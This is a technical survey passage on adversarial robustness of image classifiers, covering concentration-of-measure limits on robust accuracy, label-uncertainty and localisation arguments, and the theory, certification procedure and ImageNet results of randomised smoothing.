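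The half-space search also did better on every image dataset. The table gives the robust accuracy of a classifier that errs only on the set each search found, together with the trivial ceiling 1 − α:

| Images | ℓ∞ size | Boxes | Half-spaces | 1 − α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 96.4% | 98.7% | 99% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 92.8% | 98.3% | 99% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.1 | 88.4% | 94.0% | 95% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.3 | 82.5% | 92.0% | 95% |
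| SVHN | 0.01 | 89.8% | 94.4% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 91.9% | 94.7% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 81.9% | 93.7% | 95% |
| CIFAR-10 | 16/255 | 71.2% | 92.7% | 95% |

A crude error set shows why the half-space figures are so high. Suppose a classifier errs exactly when one particular pixel value is in the darkest 5% of its distribution. The attacker may change all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, but only the change to that one value matters, and 8/255 is about an eighth of its standard deviation. If pixel values followed a normal distribution, the expanded error set would have a probability of Φ(−1.645 + 0.125) = 6.4%, compared with 6.3% for the best half-space that Prescott and colleagues found.

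Mahloujifar and colleagues had already found a union of balls that contained 5.1% of CIFAR-10 test images. Expanding it by an ℓ2 distance of 0.49, close to the usual perturbation budget, raised that share to only 5.8%.

### What a slowly growing set proves

These estimates are lower bounds on intrinsic robustness, whereas the limit by Fawzi and colleagues is an upper bound. Some other set may expand even less than the one found by searching, in which case *h* is smaller and intrinsic robustness is higher than estimated. For CIFAR-10, the half-space result of 93.7% is higher than the estimate of 81.9%.

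For CIFAR-10, with changes of 8/255 and an error rate of at least 5%, the half-space result and the trivial ceiling together place the best possible robust accuracy between about 93.7% and 95%. Sampling error hardly affects this range, because Prescott and colleagues measured the expansion on about 30,000 images they had not used for the search. Concentration of measure can therefore force a loss of little more than one percentage point, whereas attacks of this size lower the accuracy of real networks by tens of points.

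The classifier behind the 93.7% exists only as a mathematical function, and Prescott and colleagues leave open whether any training method could find it. *From Approximation to Emergence* describes learning problems in which a robust classifier exists and the data contain enough information to identify it, but a common type of algorithm, which learns only from estimated averages over the data, cannot find it efficiently. It is not known whether classifying photographs is such a problem.

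The estimates also don't account for how close the true classes are to each other, because an attack that turns an image of a cat into an image of a dog fails if the classifier labels the new image "dog".

### Errors that a classifier would plausibly make

Comparing networks with a classifier that fails only when one pixel is dark is odd. In *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty*, Zhang and Evans (2021) objected that the concentration function ignores the labels, so it stays the same however we assign images to classes.

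They illustrated the problem with two Gaussian classes whose correct labels depend on which side of the midpoint an image falls. The error set that expands least is a half-space at the far end of one class, where the right answer is most obvious. Suppose the centres are 4 apart and each class has a standard deviation of 1. With a 5% error rate and changes of size 1, this error set allows a robust accuracy of 81%. A classifier that makes the more natural mistake of putting the boundary slightly to one side of the midpoint has a robust accuracy of only 72% at the same error rate.

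To exclude such unnatural error sets, Zhang and Evans used CIFAR-10H, which records how several people labelled each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. If η_*y*(*x*) is the share of people who gave image *x* the label *y*, and *c* is its official label, its label uncertainty is

$$1-\eta_c(x)+\max_{y\ne c}\eta_y(x).$$

If 90% of people choose the official label and 8% choose the next most popular one, the uncertainty is 0.18. It is 1 if another label is as popular as the official one, and 2 if everyone agrees on a different label. More than 80% of the test images have an uncertainty below 0.1.

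Images that networks misclassify tend to have higher uncertainty scores. For the robust networks on the RobustBench leaderboard, the average score was between 0.17 and 0.23 for misclassified images and less than 0.1 for all test images. Zhang and Evans therefore searched for the error set that expands least among those with an average uncertainty score of at least 0.17. They used unions of balls for ℓ2 changes and of cubes for ℓ∞ changes.

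At an error rate of 8% and an ℓ∞ size of 8/255, the restriction lowered the estimate from about 90% to 82%. The best network at the time had a robust accuracy of 66% at that error rate, so the restriction closed about a third of the gap. The effect is much smaller at an error rate of 5%:

| Change | Any error set | Uncertainty at least 0.17 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 87.9% | 83.8% |
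| ℓ2, 0.5 | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| ℓ2, 1.5 | 91.8% | 82.9% |

Zhang and Evans describe both sets of estimates as valid upper bounds on robustness. The exact solution of the restricted problem would be an upper bound for classifiers whose errors are at least this uncertain. But Zhang and Evans's search may miss the best set, as the box search did, so the true limit for these classifiers could be higher than 82%.

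The restriction is also fairly loose because it applies only to the average. An error set can average 0.17 if 12% of its images are badly ambiguous, with scores of 1.2, and the rest are clear, with scores of 0.03. A stricter condition might lower the ceiling further, but the threshold describes the errors of existing networks, and a better network might make different errors.

Ambiguous images do not account for most failures under attack. Zhang and Evans let a robust network abstain on the 2% of test images with the highest uncertainty. Its robust accuracy rose from 59.5% on all the images to 60.4% on the rest, so it still failed on nearly 40% of those images. Accuracy would have risen only to 60.7% even if the network had failed on every image removed. Overlapping classes also cause some Bayes error, which the uncertainty score does not measure directly.

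### A robust classifier needs localised classes

The concentration function shows how errors spread once a classifier makes some. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) found in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised, meaning that nearly all of its probability lies in a very small part of image space.

The proof uses volumes. Scale the images so that they all lie in a ball *B* of radius 1, with none close to its edge. Let *A* be the region that the classifier labels *k*, and let *A*⁻ be the part of *A* that is at least ε away from any other label. If we add a ball of radius ε around every point of *A*⁻, the result still fits inside *A*. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality, a standard result on the volume of such sums, then gives

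$$\mathrm{Vol}(A)^{1/m}\ \ge\ \mathrm{Vol}(A^-)^{1/m}+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{Vol}(B)^{1/m},$$

where *m* is the number of pixel values. Since *A* is no larger than *B*, we can replace Vol(*B*) with Vol(*A*) and rearrange:

$$\mathrm{Vol}(A^-)\ \le\ (1-\varepsilon)^m\,\mathrm{Vol}(A)\ \le\ e^{-m\varepsilon}\,\mathrm{Vol}(A).$$

If the classifier's robust error is at most δ, its robust error on at least one class is also at most δ. At least 1 − δ of that class must then lie in *A*⁻. For *m* = 3,072 and ε = 0.01, *A*⁻ takes up at most one part in 26 trillion of *A*.

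Localisation is necessary, but it is a weak requirement, because in high dimensions a slightly smaller radius gives a far smaller volume. Even a class that fills a ball of radius 0.99 evenly occupies only one part in 26 trillion of the ball of radius 1.

Concentrating each class in a small region is also not sufficient, because two classes could occupy the same region. Pal and colleagues proved that a robust classifier exists if the regions are also far enough apart. Suppose each class has all but a share δ of its probability in its own region, and at most a share γ within 2ε of the other classes' regions. Then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. It gives label *k* to every point within ε of class *k*'s region, except points that are also within ε of another class's region.

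They suggest that a different construction might need a separation of only ε instead of 2ε, but this cannot work in general. If an image of a cat and an image of a dog are 1.5ε apart, the point halfway between them is within ε of both, and any label it gets will be wrong for at least one of them.

Pal and colleagues argue that photographs should meet the separation condition, since a small change to a picture of a dog does not make it a cat. This is plausible for small changes, but they did not measure it on the underlying distribution. *Concave Certificates* (2026) gives a necessary and sufficient condition, but it applies to a particular classifier on a finite set of data points, so it does not show whether a robust classifier exists for all photographs.

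### Two meanings of "concentrated"

Several papers prove that concentrated data prevent robustness, while Pal and colleagues prove that robustness requires concentrated data. The results appear to contradict each other because "concentrated" refers to two different properties. In the earlier papers it refers to concentration of measure, which means that every set of non-negligible probability has most of the distribution close to it. Pal and colleagues originally used it to mean that some set of tiny volume contains most of the distribution. In *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization*, Pal, Vidal and Sulam (2024) called their property localisation to avoid the confusion, and pointed out that a uniform distribution on a small cube has both properties.

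Two such cubes show how the theorems fit together. Suppose each image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, each drawn uniformly from 0 to 0.1 in one class and from 0.9 to 1 in the other. The classes are 0.8 × √3072 ≈ 44 apart, so a classifier that picks the nearer cube makes no errors and withstands any ℓ2 change smaller than 22.

But each cube is also concentrated in the first sense. If a classifier is wrong on just 1% of one cube, at least half of that cube lies within 0.1 of an error. (Each value is 0.1Φ(*z*) for a standard normal *z*, so the cube has a generator with Lipschitz constant 0.04, and 2.33 × 0.04 ≈ 0.09.) A robust classifier can exist because the classes are localised and separated, but concentration of measure makes a classifier fragile if it has errors inside a class.

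The theorem by Shafahi and colleagues for the unit cube doesn't require any errors, so it might seem to rule out the robust classifier here. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, give a corrected version. If a classifier assigns less than half of the cube's volume to a class, the share of that class that is misclassified or within ε of another answer is at least

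$$1-U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

where *U* is the highest probability density of the class. If the class fills the whole cube evenly, *U* = 1 and the bound is 99.3% at ε = 1, for any number of pixels. For a class confined to a cube of side 0.1, *U* is 10³⁰⁷², and the bound is negative until ε reaches about 47. The theorem is correct in both cases but tells us nothing useful about the localised class.

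### How localised are real image classes?

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured localisation on photographs of vegetable seeds and of food, and on AI-generated images sorted by the model that made them. For each class, they computed the volume of a box containing all its images, with sides along the directions in which the images vary. They wrote this volume as e^(−λ*m*), so a larger λ means stronger localisation. From 32 × 32 to 96 × 96 pixels, the average λ rose from 0.80 to 2.91 for the seeds and from 0.82 to 2.27 for the food.

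With λ = 0.80, the bound by Shafahi and colleagues is uninformative until the root mean square change per pixel value reaches about half the full brightness range. Actual attacks needed changes of about 1% of the range or less.

The exact values of λ are doubtful. Each seed class has only 300 photographs, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made 100 altered copies of each photograph to have more images than pixel values. A box around these copies is probably much smaller than a box around the whole class. Much of the localisation is also common to all classes. For the seed dataset as a whole, λ was 0.43 at the lowest resolution and 2.31 at the highest, so λ is weak evidence of whether the classes are far apart.

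The same researchers trained networks at resolutions from 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 and found that attacks became easier as resolution increased, even though the classes appeared more localised. For one seed classifier built on CLIP, a network pretrained on captioned images, the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of images fell tenfold, from 1.74 millionths to 0.173 millionths.

In ℓ2 length, however, that change nearly doubled, from about 0.15 to 0.29, because the larger images have 39 times as many values. If the classifier had treated each large image as an enlarged copy of the small one, the length would have grown 6.25-fold. The classifier therefore became less robust relative to the size of the image, but its ℓ2 robustness radius did not shrink. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the data's geometry or the networks' architecture is the cause.

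## How does randomised smoothing guarantee robustness?

Randomised smoothing does not require anyone to analyse the network itself, only its answers to noisy copies of an image. Let *f* be the base classifier, and let ε be a list of independent normal numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, one for each pixel value. The smoothed classifier *f*_σ returns the label that *f* is most likely to give to *x* + ε:

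$$f_\sigma(x)=\arg\max_c\ \mathbb P\big(f(x+\varepsilon)=c\big).$$

The noise is much larger than the perturbations it protects against. A 224 × 224 colour photograph has 150,528 values, so noise with σ = 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 194, whereas the perturbations have lengths of around 1. But in the direction of any one perturbation, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.5. A perturbation of length 0.1 therefore shifts the distribution of noisy copies by a fifth of a standard deviation, and the original and shifted distributions overlap almost completely.

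Because the two clouds overlap this much, the probability of any set of images differs between them by at most 2Φ(0.1) − 1, or 8 percentage points. This guarantees that if *f* labels 70% of the noisy copies "cat", it will still label at least 62% of them "cat" after any change of length 0.1, so the smoothed classifier's answer stays the same.

### From differential privacy to the 2019 bound

In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy*, Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues (2018) took the idea from differential privacy, a technique for publishing results from a database without revealing anyone's record. It adds enough noise that changing one record barely changes the probability of any published result. They treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records.

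Let *p*_A be the probability of the most likely label under noise and *p*_B that of the runner-up. Let *p*′_A and *p*′_B be the probabilities of the same two labels after someone perturbs the image. Differential privacy limits how much any probability can grow, to a factor e^β plus a constant γ, so

$$p_A\le e^{\beta}p'_A+\gamma\qquad\text{and}\qquad p'_B\le e^{\beta}p_B+\gamma.$$

Combining the two shows that *p*′_A stays above *p*′_B if

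$$p_A>e^{2\beta}p_B+(1+e^{\beta})\gamma.$$

For Gaussian noise, a standard result allows any β up to 1 when σ = (‖δ‖₂/β)√(2 ln(1.25/γ)). The certified radius is the largest ‖δ‖₂ for which some β and γ meet both conditions.

Lecuyer and colleagues averaged the network's scores over the noise instead of counting labels, but the argument is the same. For ImageNet, they added the noise inside a small autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce its input, which they placed in front of an existing classifier. This gave the first certified accuracy on ImageNet, 59% for ℓ2 changes smaller than 0.09. Accuracy without an attack fell from 77.5% to 68.3%.

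Li, Wang and colleagues (2018), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, obtained a larger radius from the Rényi divergence, a measure of how different two distributions are. For the two clouds of noisy images, the divergence of order ρ is ρ‖δ‖₂²/(2σ²). Running the images through a classifier can only reduce it. Li and colleagues calculated the smallest divergence that could make a different label the most likely one. If *p*_B = 1 − *p*_A, this gives

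$$R=\max_{\rho>1}\ \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2}{\rho}\,\log\frac{1}{2M_\rho}},\qquad M_\rho=\Big(\frac{p_A^{1-\rho}+p_B^{1-\rho}}{2}\Big)^{\frac{1}{1-\rho}}.$$

Cohen and colleagues then found the best possible radius by working out which base classifier would be worst for the defender. The table compares the arguments for σ = 0.5, *p*_A = 0.99 and *p*_B = 0.01.

| Argument | Certified ℓ2 radius |
|---|---|
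| Differential privacy (Lecuyer and colleagues) | 0.28 |
| Overlap of the two clouds, as above | 0.66 |
| Rényi divergence (Li and colleagues) | 0.95 |
| Worst base classifier (Cohen and colleagues) | 1.16 |

The smoothed classifier is the same in every row. Only the proof differs.

### The worst base classifier

The theorem by Cohen and colleagues states that the smoothed classifier gives the same answer for every perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

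$$R=\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

With two classes, *p*_B = 1 − *p*_A and the formula simplifies to *R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A). To prove this case, suppose *f* labels a noisy copy of *x* "cat" with probability *p*_A, above one half. We want to know how low that probability can fall when an attacker adds δ to *x*.

Let *X* = *x* + ε be a noisy copy of the original image and *Y* = *x* + δ + ε a noisy copy of the altered one. At any point *z*, the density of *Y* divided by the density of *X* is

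$$\exp\Big(\frac{\delta\cdot(z-x)}{\sigma^2}-\frac{\|\delta\|_2^2}{2\sigma^2}\Big).$$

This ratio depends only on how far *z* lies from *x* in the direction of δ, and it increases with that distance. An attacker would therefore like the "cat" region to contain the points where the ratio is lowest, because those points lose the most probability when the cloud moves. They form a half-space with a boundary perpendicular to δ:

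$$H=\{z:\ \delta\cdot(z-x)\le\sigma\|\delta\|_2\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)\}.$$

In the direction of δ the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, so *X* falls in *H* with probability *p*_A, as required.

To see that no other region is worse, let *S* be the region that *f* actually labels "cat", and let *t* be the density ratio on the boundary of *H*. Since *S* and *H* are equally likely to contain *X*, the part of *S* outside *H* has the same probability under *X* as the part of *H* outside *S*. Moving from *X* to *Y* multiplies the probability of the first part by at least *t* and that of the second by at most *t*. So *Y* is at least as likely to fall in *S* as in *H*:

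$$\mathbb P(Y\in S)\ \ge\ \mathbb P(Y\in H)=\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A)-\frac{\|\delta\|_2}{\sigma}\Big).$$

The right side is above one half exactly when ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A), which proves the theorem for two classes. The comparison of regions comes from the Neyman–Pearson lemma in statistics, which identifies the best test for deciding which of two distributions produced a sample. Half-spaces are also the extreme case of the isoperimetric inequality used to derive the limit.

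For σ = 0.5 and *p*_A = 0.99, the probability of "cat" is at least 91% after a change of length 0.5 and at least 63% after a change of length 1. It could fall to 50% at a length of 1.16.

With more than two classes, the proof needs a second half-space, on the far side of *x*, whose probability rises as much as the runner-up's could. The runner-up's probability after the perturbation δ is therefore at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*_B) + ‖δ‖₂/σ), and setting this equal to the lower bound for the leading label gives the general formula for the radius. A low *p*_B makes the radius considerably larger. If the leading label has probability 0.6 and no other has more than 0.1, the radius for σ = 0.5 is 0.38, compared with 0.13 if a single runner-up has the remaining 0.4. The leading label doesn't need a majority, since probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 still give a radius of 0.26.

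### What does "tight" mean?

For every perturbation longer than *R*, Cohen and colleagues construct a base classifier that has the given *p*_A and *p*_B but whose smoothed version changes its prediction. In the two-class case, this is the half-space classifier from the proof. So nobody can use these two probabilities alone to certify a larger radius, or any larger region that contains the ball of radius *R*.

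The worst-case classifier depends on the direction of δ, but in practice the base classifier is fixed and may be far from the worst case in every direction. Proving a larger radius for it would require more information about how it behaves.

The guarantee is exact when the base classifier is linear and has two classes. Noise centred on an image is more likely to fall on the image's side of the flat boundary than on the other side, so smoothing doesn't change any of the classifier's predictions. The formula then gives the distance from the image to the boundary.

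At the other extreme, the certified radius can be tiny when the true radius is infinite. Cohen and colleagues prove this with a one-dimensional base classifier that answers −1 on an interval around zero and 1 everywhere else. Take σ = 1 and let the interval run from −0.61 to 0.61. Noise centred at zero lands in the interval about 46% of the time, and noise centred anywhere else lands in it less often. The smoothed classifier therefore answers 1 everywhere, so its true radius is infinite. But at zero *p*_A is only 54%, which gives a certified radius of 0.1. The certified radius is this small because *p*_A would also be 54% if the base classifier answered −1 on a half-space starting about 0.1 from zero, and the smoothed classifier's answer would then change at that distance.

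### Whose robustness, and for which images?

The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, so anyone who deploys the base classifier instead has no guarantee. Suppose we change the base classifier's answer at a single point extremely close to an image. Random noise has probability zero of landing exactly on that point, so *p*_A and the certificate stay the same, but the base classifier's robustness radius is now almost zero.

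The theorem also holds for any base classifier, even one that gives random answers, so smoothing works for networks that are too large for other verifiers. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) still uses the 2019 formula, and points out that the certificate can apply to any classifier because it depends only on the label probabilities.

The theorem also assumes nothing about where images come from, so the certificate is equally valid for a photograph, a drawing or television static. Unlike in the limit by Fawzi and colleagues, the Gaussian distribution here describes noise that the defender adds, so it is correct by construction.

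### The CERTIFY procedure

For a neural network there is no practical way to compute *p*_A exactly. Cohen and colleagues estimate it with a procedure called CERTIFY, which *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) still describes as typical:

1. Run the base classifier on a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most frequent label as a guess at the smoothed classifier's answer.
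2. Run it on a much larger number of new copies, usually 100,000, and count how often it gives that label.
3. From the count, compute a lower confidence bound on *p*_A. With 99.9% confidence, the true probability is at least this high.
4. If the bound is above one half, return the label and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

Suppose σ = 0.5 and the base classifier labels about 99,100 of the 100,000 copies "cat". The observed share is 0.991, and the standard Clopper–Pearson method gives a lower confidence bound of 0.99. Since Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326, the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.326 = 1.16. Using the observed share directly would give 1.18, so allowing for sampling error reduces the radius by only about 0.02.

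The first and second steps use separate copies because a label's count in the batch used to choose it tends to overstate its probability. A wrong guess in the first step is usually harmless, because the guessed label's lower bound from the second batch will rarely be above one half, and the procedure abstains when it isn't.

CERTIFY replaces *p*_B with 1 minus the lower bound on *p*_A, as if a single runner-up label received all the other answers. It therefore abstains in the example with probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1, although the full formula gives a positive radius. Cohen and colleagues found that this simplification usually makes little difference, because most of the remaining answers tend to go to one label.

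Each certificate has a 0.1% chance of error, which comes only from the random noise samples, so a certified accuracy computed over many images may include a few false certificates. Cohen and colleagues give a correction that, on 500 test images, turns a measured certified accuracy of 49% into a lower bound of about 48%, with 99.9% confidence. The choice of test images adds more uncertainty, because an estimate of accuracy on all such images from a random sample of 500 has a margin of error of roughly 4 percentage points either way.

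### Giving an answer in practice

The certificate applies to an ideal classifier that always returns the most likely label. A real system must estimate that label from a limited number of noisy copies of the image. Cohen and colleagues use a second procedure, PREDICT, which returns the most frequent label if its lead over the runner-up is statistically significant and otherwise abstains. The chance that it returns a label other than the ideal classifier's is at most 0.1%.

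On ImageNet with σ = 0.25 and 100 noisy copies, PREDICT took 0.15 seconds per image, was correct on 65% of images and abstained on 12%. With 10,000 copies, abstentions fell to 1%, but accuracy rose only to 69%, because the smoothed classifier misclassifies most of the images on which PREDICT had abstained.

An attacker can make PREDICT abstain without breaking the guarantee. In the example with a radius of 1.16, a change of length 1.1 could reduce the probability of "cat" to 55%. The ideal classifier would still answer "cat", but PREDICT would usually abstain if it used only 100 copies. If abstentions would be a problem, Cohen and colleagues suggest certifying a smaller radius within which the leading label keeps a stated margin.

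Lecuyer and colleagues also note that an attacker who can submit the same image many times has more chances of getting a noise sample that gives a wrong result. An attacker who controls the source of randomness could do more damage, because the theorem requires noise that the attacker cannot choose.

### The largest radius that sampling can certify

Even a perfect set of samples does not prove that *p*_A is 1. Suppose all *n* noisy copies receive the same label. If the true probability were *p*, this would happen with probability *pⁿ*, so at 99.9% confidence we can rule out only values of *p* for which *pⁿ* is below 0.001. The lower bound is 0.001^(1/*n*), and the largest radius that the procedure can certify is

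$$R_{\max}=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\big(0.001^{1/n}\big).$$

| Noisy copies, all with the same label | Largest certified radius |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 2.46σ |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ |

The certified radius grows slowly with the number of noisy copies because the tails of the normal distribution are thin. Certifying a radius of 4σ takes about 218,000 copies, all classified the same way, and 5σ takes about 24 million. This cap on the certified radius applies even to a base classifier that labels every image "cat", whose true radius is infinite.

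With 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius is capped at 0.95 for σ = 0.25, 1.91 for σ = 0.5 and 3.81 for σ = 1, so certified accuracy drops abruptly to zero at these radii. The drop results from the number of samples and does not show that the smoothed classifier suddenly becomes fragile there.

Sampling also takes up most of the method's computing time. Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for an ImageNet image, on a single graphics processor of the time. *RRISE* (2026) estimates that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images this way takes over 1,500 processor-hours. It proposes training another network to predict the label probabilities directly, then calibrating the predictions once so that the resulting radii are valid with high probability.

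### Training the base classifier

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the radius is useful only if the base classifier classifies images correctly under heavy noise. An ordinary network is trained only on clean images, and noise of this size moves a photograph far from all of them. Lecuyer and colleagues found that certified accuracy was close to zero when they trained without noise.

Cohen and colleagues therefore added Gaussian noise to the training images, with the same σ as for smoothing. Training with a different amount lowered the certified accuracy, and too little noise seemed worse than too much. In effect, smoothing replaces the problem of resisting an intelligent attacker with the problem of recognising images under random noise, which ordinary supervised training handles fairly well.

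### Results on ImageNet in 2019

Cohen and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a standard network with 50 layers, as the base classifier and certified 500 ImageNet images. The table gives the certified accuracy at each ℓ2 radius.

| Noise | No attack | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| σ = 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

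The best certified accuracies at radii of 0.5, 1, 2 and 3 are 49%, 37%, 19% and 12%. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. These were the first substantial ℓ2 guarantees on full-size ImageNet images, though later methods have improved on them.

The paper's summary of these results gives σ = 0.50 as the noise level for the 19% at radius 2. That must be a misprint, since 100,000 samples cannot certify a radius above 1.91 at that noise level. The full results in its appendix give σ = 1.00.

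More noise allows larger certified radii, but it lowers the certified accuracy at small radii and lowers the accuracy without an attack from 67% to 44%. No smoothed classifier in the table achieves all four of the best results, so a user has to choose the noise level σ according to the size of attack that matters.

On CIFAR-10, with a 110-layer network, the best certified accuracy was 61% at a radius of 0.25, 43% at 0.5, 22% at 1 and 14% at 1.5. Cohen and colleagues also compared smoothing with a method by Eric Wong and colleagues that trains and certifies a network directly. When both used the same small network, smoothing had higher certified accuracy at all but the smallest radii. With the larger network, it was better at every radius. The comparison slightly favours smoothing, because the certificates by Wong and colleagues, unlike those from smoothing, have no chance of error.

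### How much larger is the true radius?

Because the base classifier is probably not the worst possible one, the smoothed classifier should often be more robust than its certificate guarantees. Cohen and colleagues tested this by attacking a smoothed ImageNet classifier with σ = 0.25. They used a form of projected gradient descent that averaged the direction of steepest increase in error over several noisy copies of the image at each step.

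Cohen and colleagues took each image that the classifier labelled correctly with a certified radius *R* and searched for an adversarial perturbation of length up to 1.5*R*, and then up to 2*R*. They succeeded for 17% of these images at 1.5*R* and for 53% at 2*R*, so the true radius is less than twice the guarantee for about half of the images.

The other 47% may be robust well beyond 2*R*, but attacks on smoothed classifiers are especially likely to miss perturbations, because each step relies on a noisy estimate of the best direction.

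Some of the slack also comes from sampling rather than from the theorem. With σ = 0.25 and the 99% confidence that Cohen and colleagues used in this test, the certified radius is just under 1 even if all 100,000 noisy copies of an image receive the same label. More samples could raise the guarantee for such an image without changing the classifier. For images whose certified radius is well below this cap, more samples would make little difference, and a larger guarantee for the same smoothed classifier would need information beyond *p*_A and *p*_B.

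## Why do the limit and the guarantee rest on the same inequality?

The proof of the limit enlarges a set, and the proof of the smoothing guarantee shifts the noise distribution. Half-spaces are the extreme case in both. Among sets of equal probability, they gain the least probability when enlarged, and their probability can change the most when the noise shifts.

Both facts fit on one line. Let *A* be any set of images, let ε be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, and let *p* be the probability that *x* + ε falls in *A*. Let *v* be a move of length *s*, and let *A*ₛ be the set *A* enlarged by *s*. Then

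$$\mathbb P(x+v+\varepsilon\in A)\ \le\ \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p)+\frac{s}{\sigma}\Big)\ \le\ \mathbb P(x+\varepsilon\in A_s).$$

Bakry, Gentil and Ledoux combined these two inequalities in *On Harnack inequalities and optimal transportation* (2012), seven years before Cohen and colleagues published their guarantee. Their version also covers curved spaces. If *p* is 1% and *s* = σ, the middle value is 9.2%, so moving the noise by one standard deviation can raise the probability of *A* to at most 9.2%, while enlarging *A* by the same distance raises it to at least that much.

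The left side can't exceed the right, because if *x* + *v* + ε is in *A*, then *x* + ε is within *s* of *A*. It is harder to show that the value for a half-space always lies between the two.

The limit uses the right-hand inequality, with *A* as the set of latent vectors with a different label. The guarantee uses the left-hand one, with *A* as the set of images that the base classifier does not label "cat". If that set has probability 1 − *p*_A before the image is changed, its probability stays below one half for every change shorter than σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A).

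For very small moves, both inequalities involve the function *I*(*p*) = φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*)), where φ is the standard normal density. With σ = 1, the size of a set's boundary is the rate at which the set gains probability as it starts to grow. By the isoperimetric inequality, as stated in *Rigidity phenomenons for an infinite dimension diffusion operator* (Bouyrie, 2017), a set of probability *p* has a boundary of at least *I*(*p*). If the noise moves and the set stays fixed, the set's probability changes at a rate of at most *I*(*p*). For *p* = ½, *I*(*p*) is about 0.40.

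The two rates differ when parts of the set's boundary face different directions. Growing the set adds probability along its whole boundary, but moving the noise adds probability on one side and removes it on the other, so the contributions from parts that face opposite ways cancel. A flat boundary faces the same way everywhere, so nothing cancels and the rates are equal.

### A Lipschitz constant of 1/σ

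Let *h* be any function that assigns each image a number between 0 and 1, and let *ĥ*(*x*) be the average of *h*(*x* + ε) over the noise. Then Φ⁻¹(*ĥ*) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ:

$$\big|\Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x))-\Phi^{-1}(\hat h(x'))\big|\ \le\ \frac{\|x-x'\|_2}{\sigma}.$$

Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, give a short proof. The rate at which *ĥ* changes in a direction *u* of length 1 is

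$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\big[h(x+\varepsilon)\,(u\cdot\varepsilon)\big].$$

Suppose *ĥ*(*x*) = *p*. This rate is greatest when *h* is the indicator of a half-space, equal to 1 where *u*·ε is largest and 0 elsewhere. The rate is then *I*(*p*)/σ. The derivative of Φ⁻¹ at *p* is 1/*I*(*p*), so by the chain rule Φ⁻¹(*ĥ*) changes at a rate of at most 1/σ.

The smoothing radius follows from applying the result to *p*_A and *p*_B, the probabilities of the leading label and the runner-up. A perturbation δ lowers Φ⁻¹(*p*_A) by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ and raises Φ⁻¹(*p*_B) by at most the same amount. These two values can't become equal until 2‖δ‖₂/σ reaches the original gap between them, so the certified radius is σ/2 times that gap, as Cohen and colleagues proved.

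This is a standard Lipschitz certificate, the lead divided by the fastest rate at which it can shrink. Brau and colleagues point out that the Lipschitz constant depends only on the noise, not on the base classifier. Averaging makes *ĥ* smooth, however jagged *h* is.

For two classes, the easiest version to use is in *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025), which states that σΦ⁻¹(*p*) changes by no more than the distance moved. The predicted class changes only where this quantity is zero, so its value at an image is the certified radius there.

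The transformation Φ⁻¹ matters most when the classifier is confident. The probability *ĥ* itself is also Lipschitz, with constant 0.40/σ, but a lead in probability is never more than 1. A proof based on that constant can't certify more than 1.25σ, even if every noisy copy has the same label. For σ = 0.5 and probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, it gives a radius of 0.61 instead of 1.16. (Salman and colleagues use a constant twice as large as necessary for this simpler version, so their ceiling is 0.63σ.)

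The half-space is the worst case only because *h* may jump from 0 to 1. *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing* (2025) shows that if the base classifier's scores are themselves Lipschitz, the worst case is a gradual slope instead of a step, and the certified radius is larger.

### One distance in two roles

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, applied the isoperimetric inequality to noisy copies of a single image. Suppose the base classifier labels a share *p*_A of them correctly, with *p*_A above one half. Its errors then have probability 1 − *p*_A, and the inequality implies that at least half of the noisy copies lie within σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A) of an error. The median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is therefore at most σΦ⁻¹(*p*_A).

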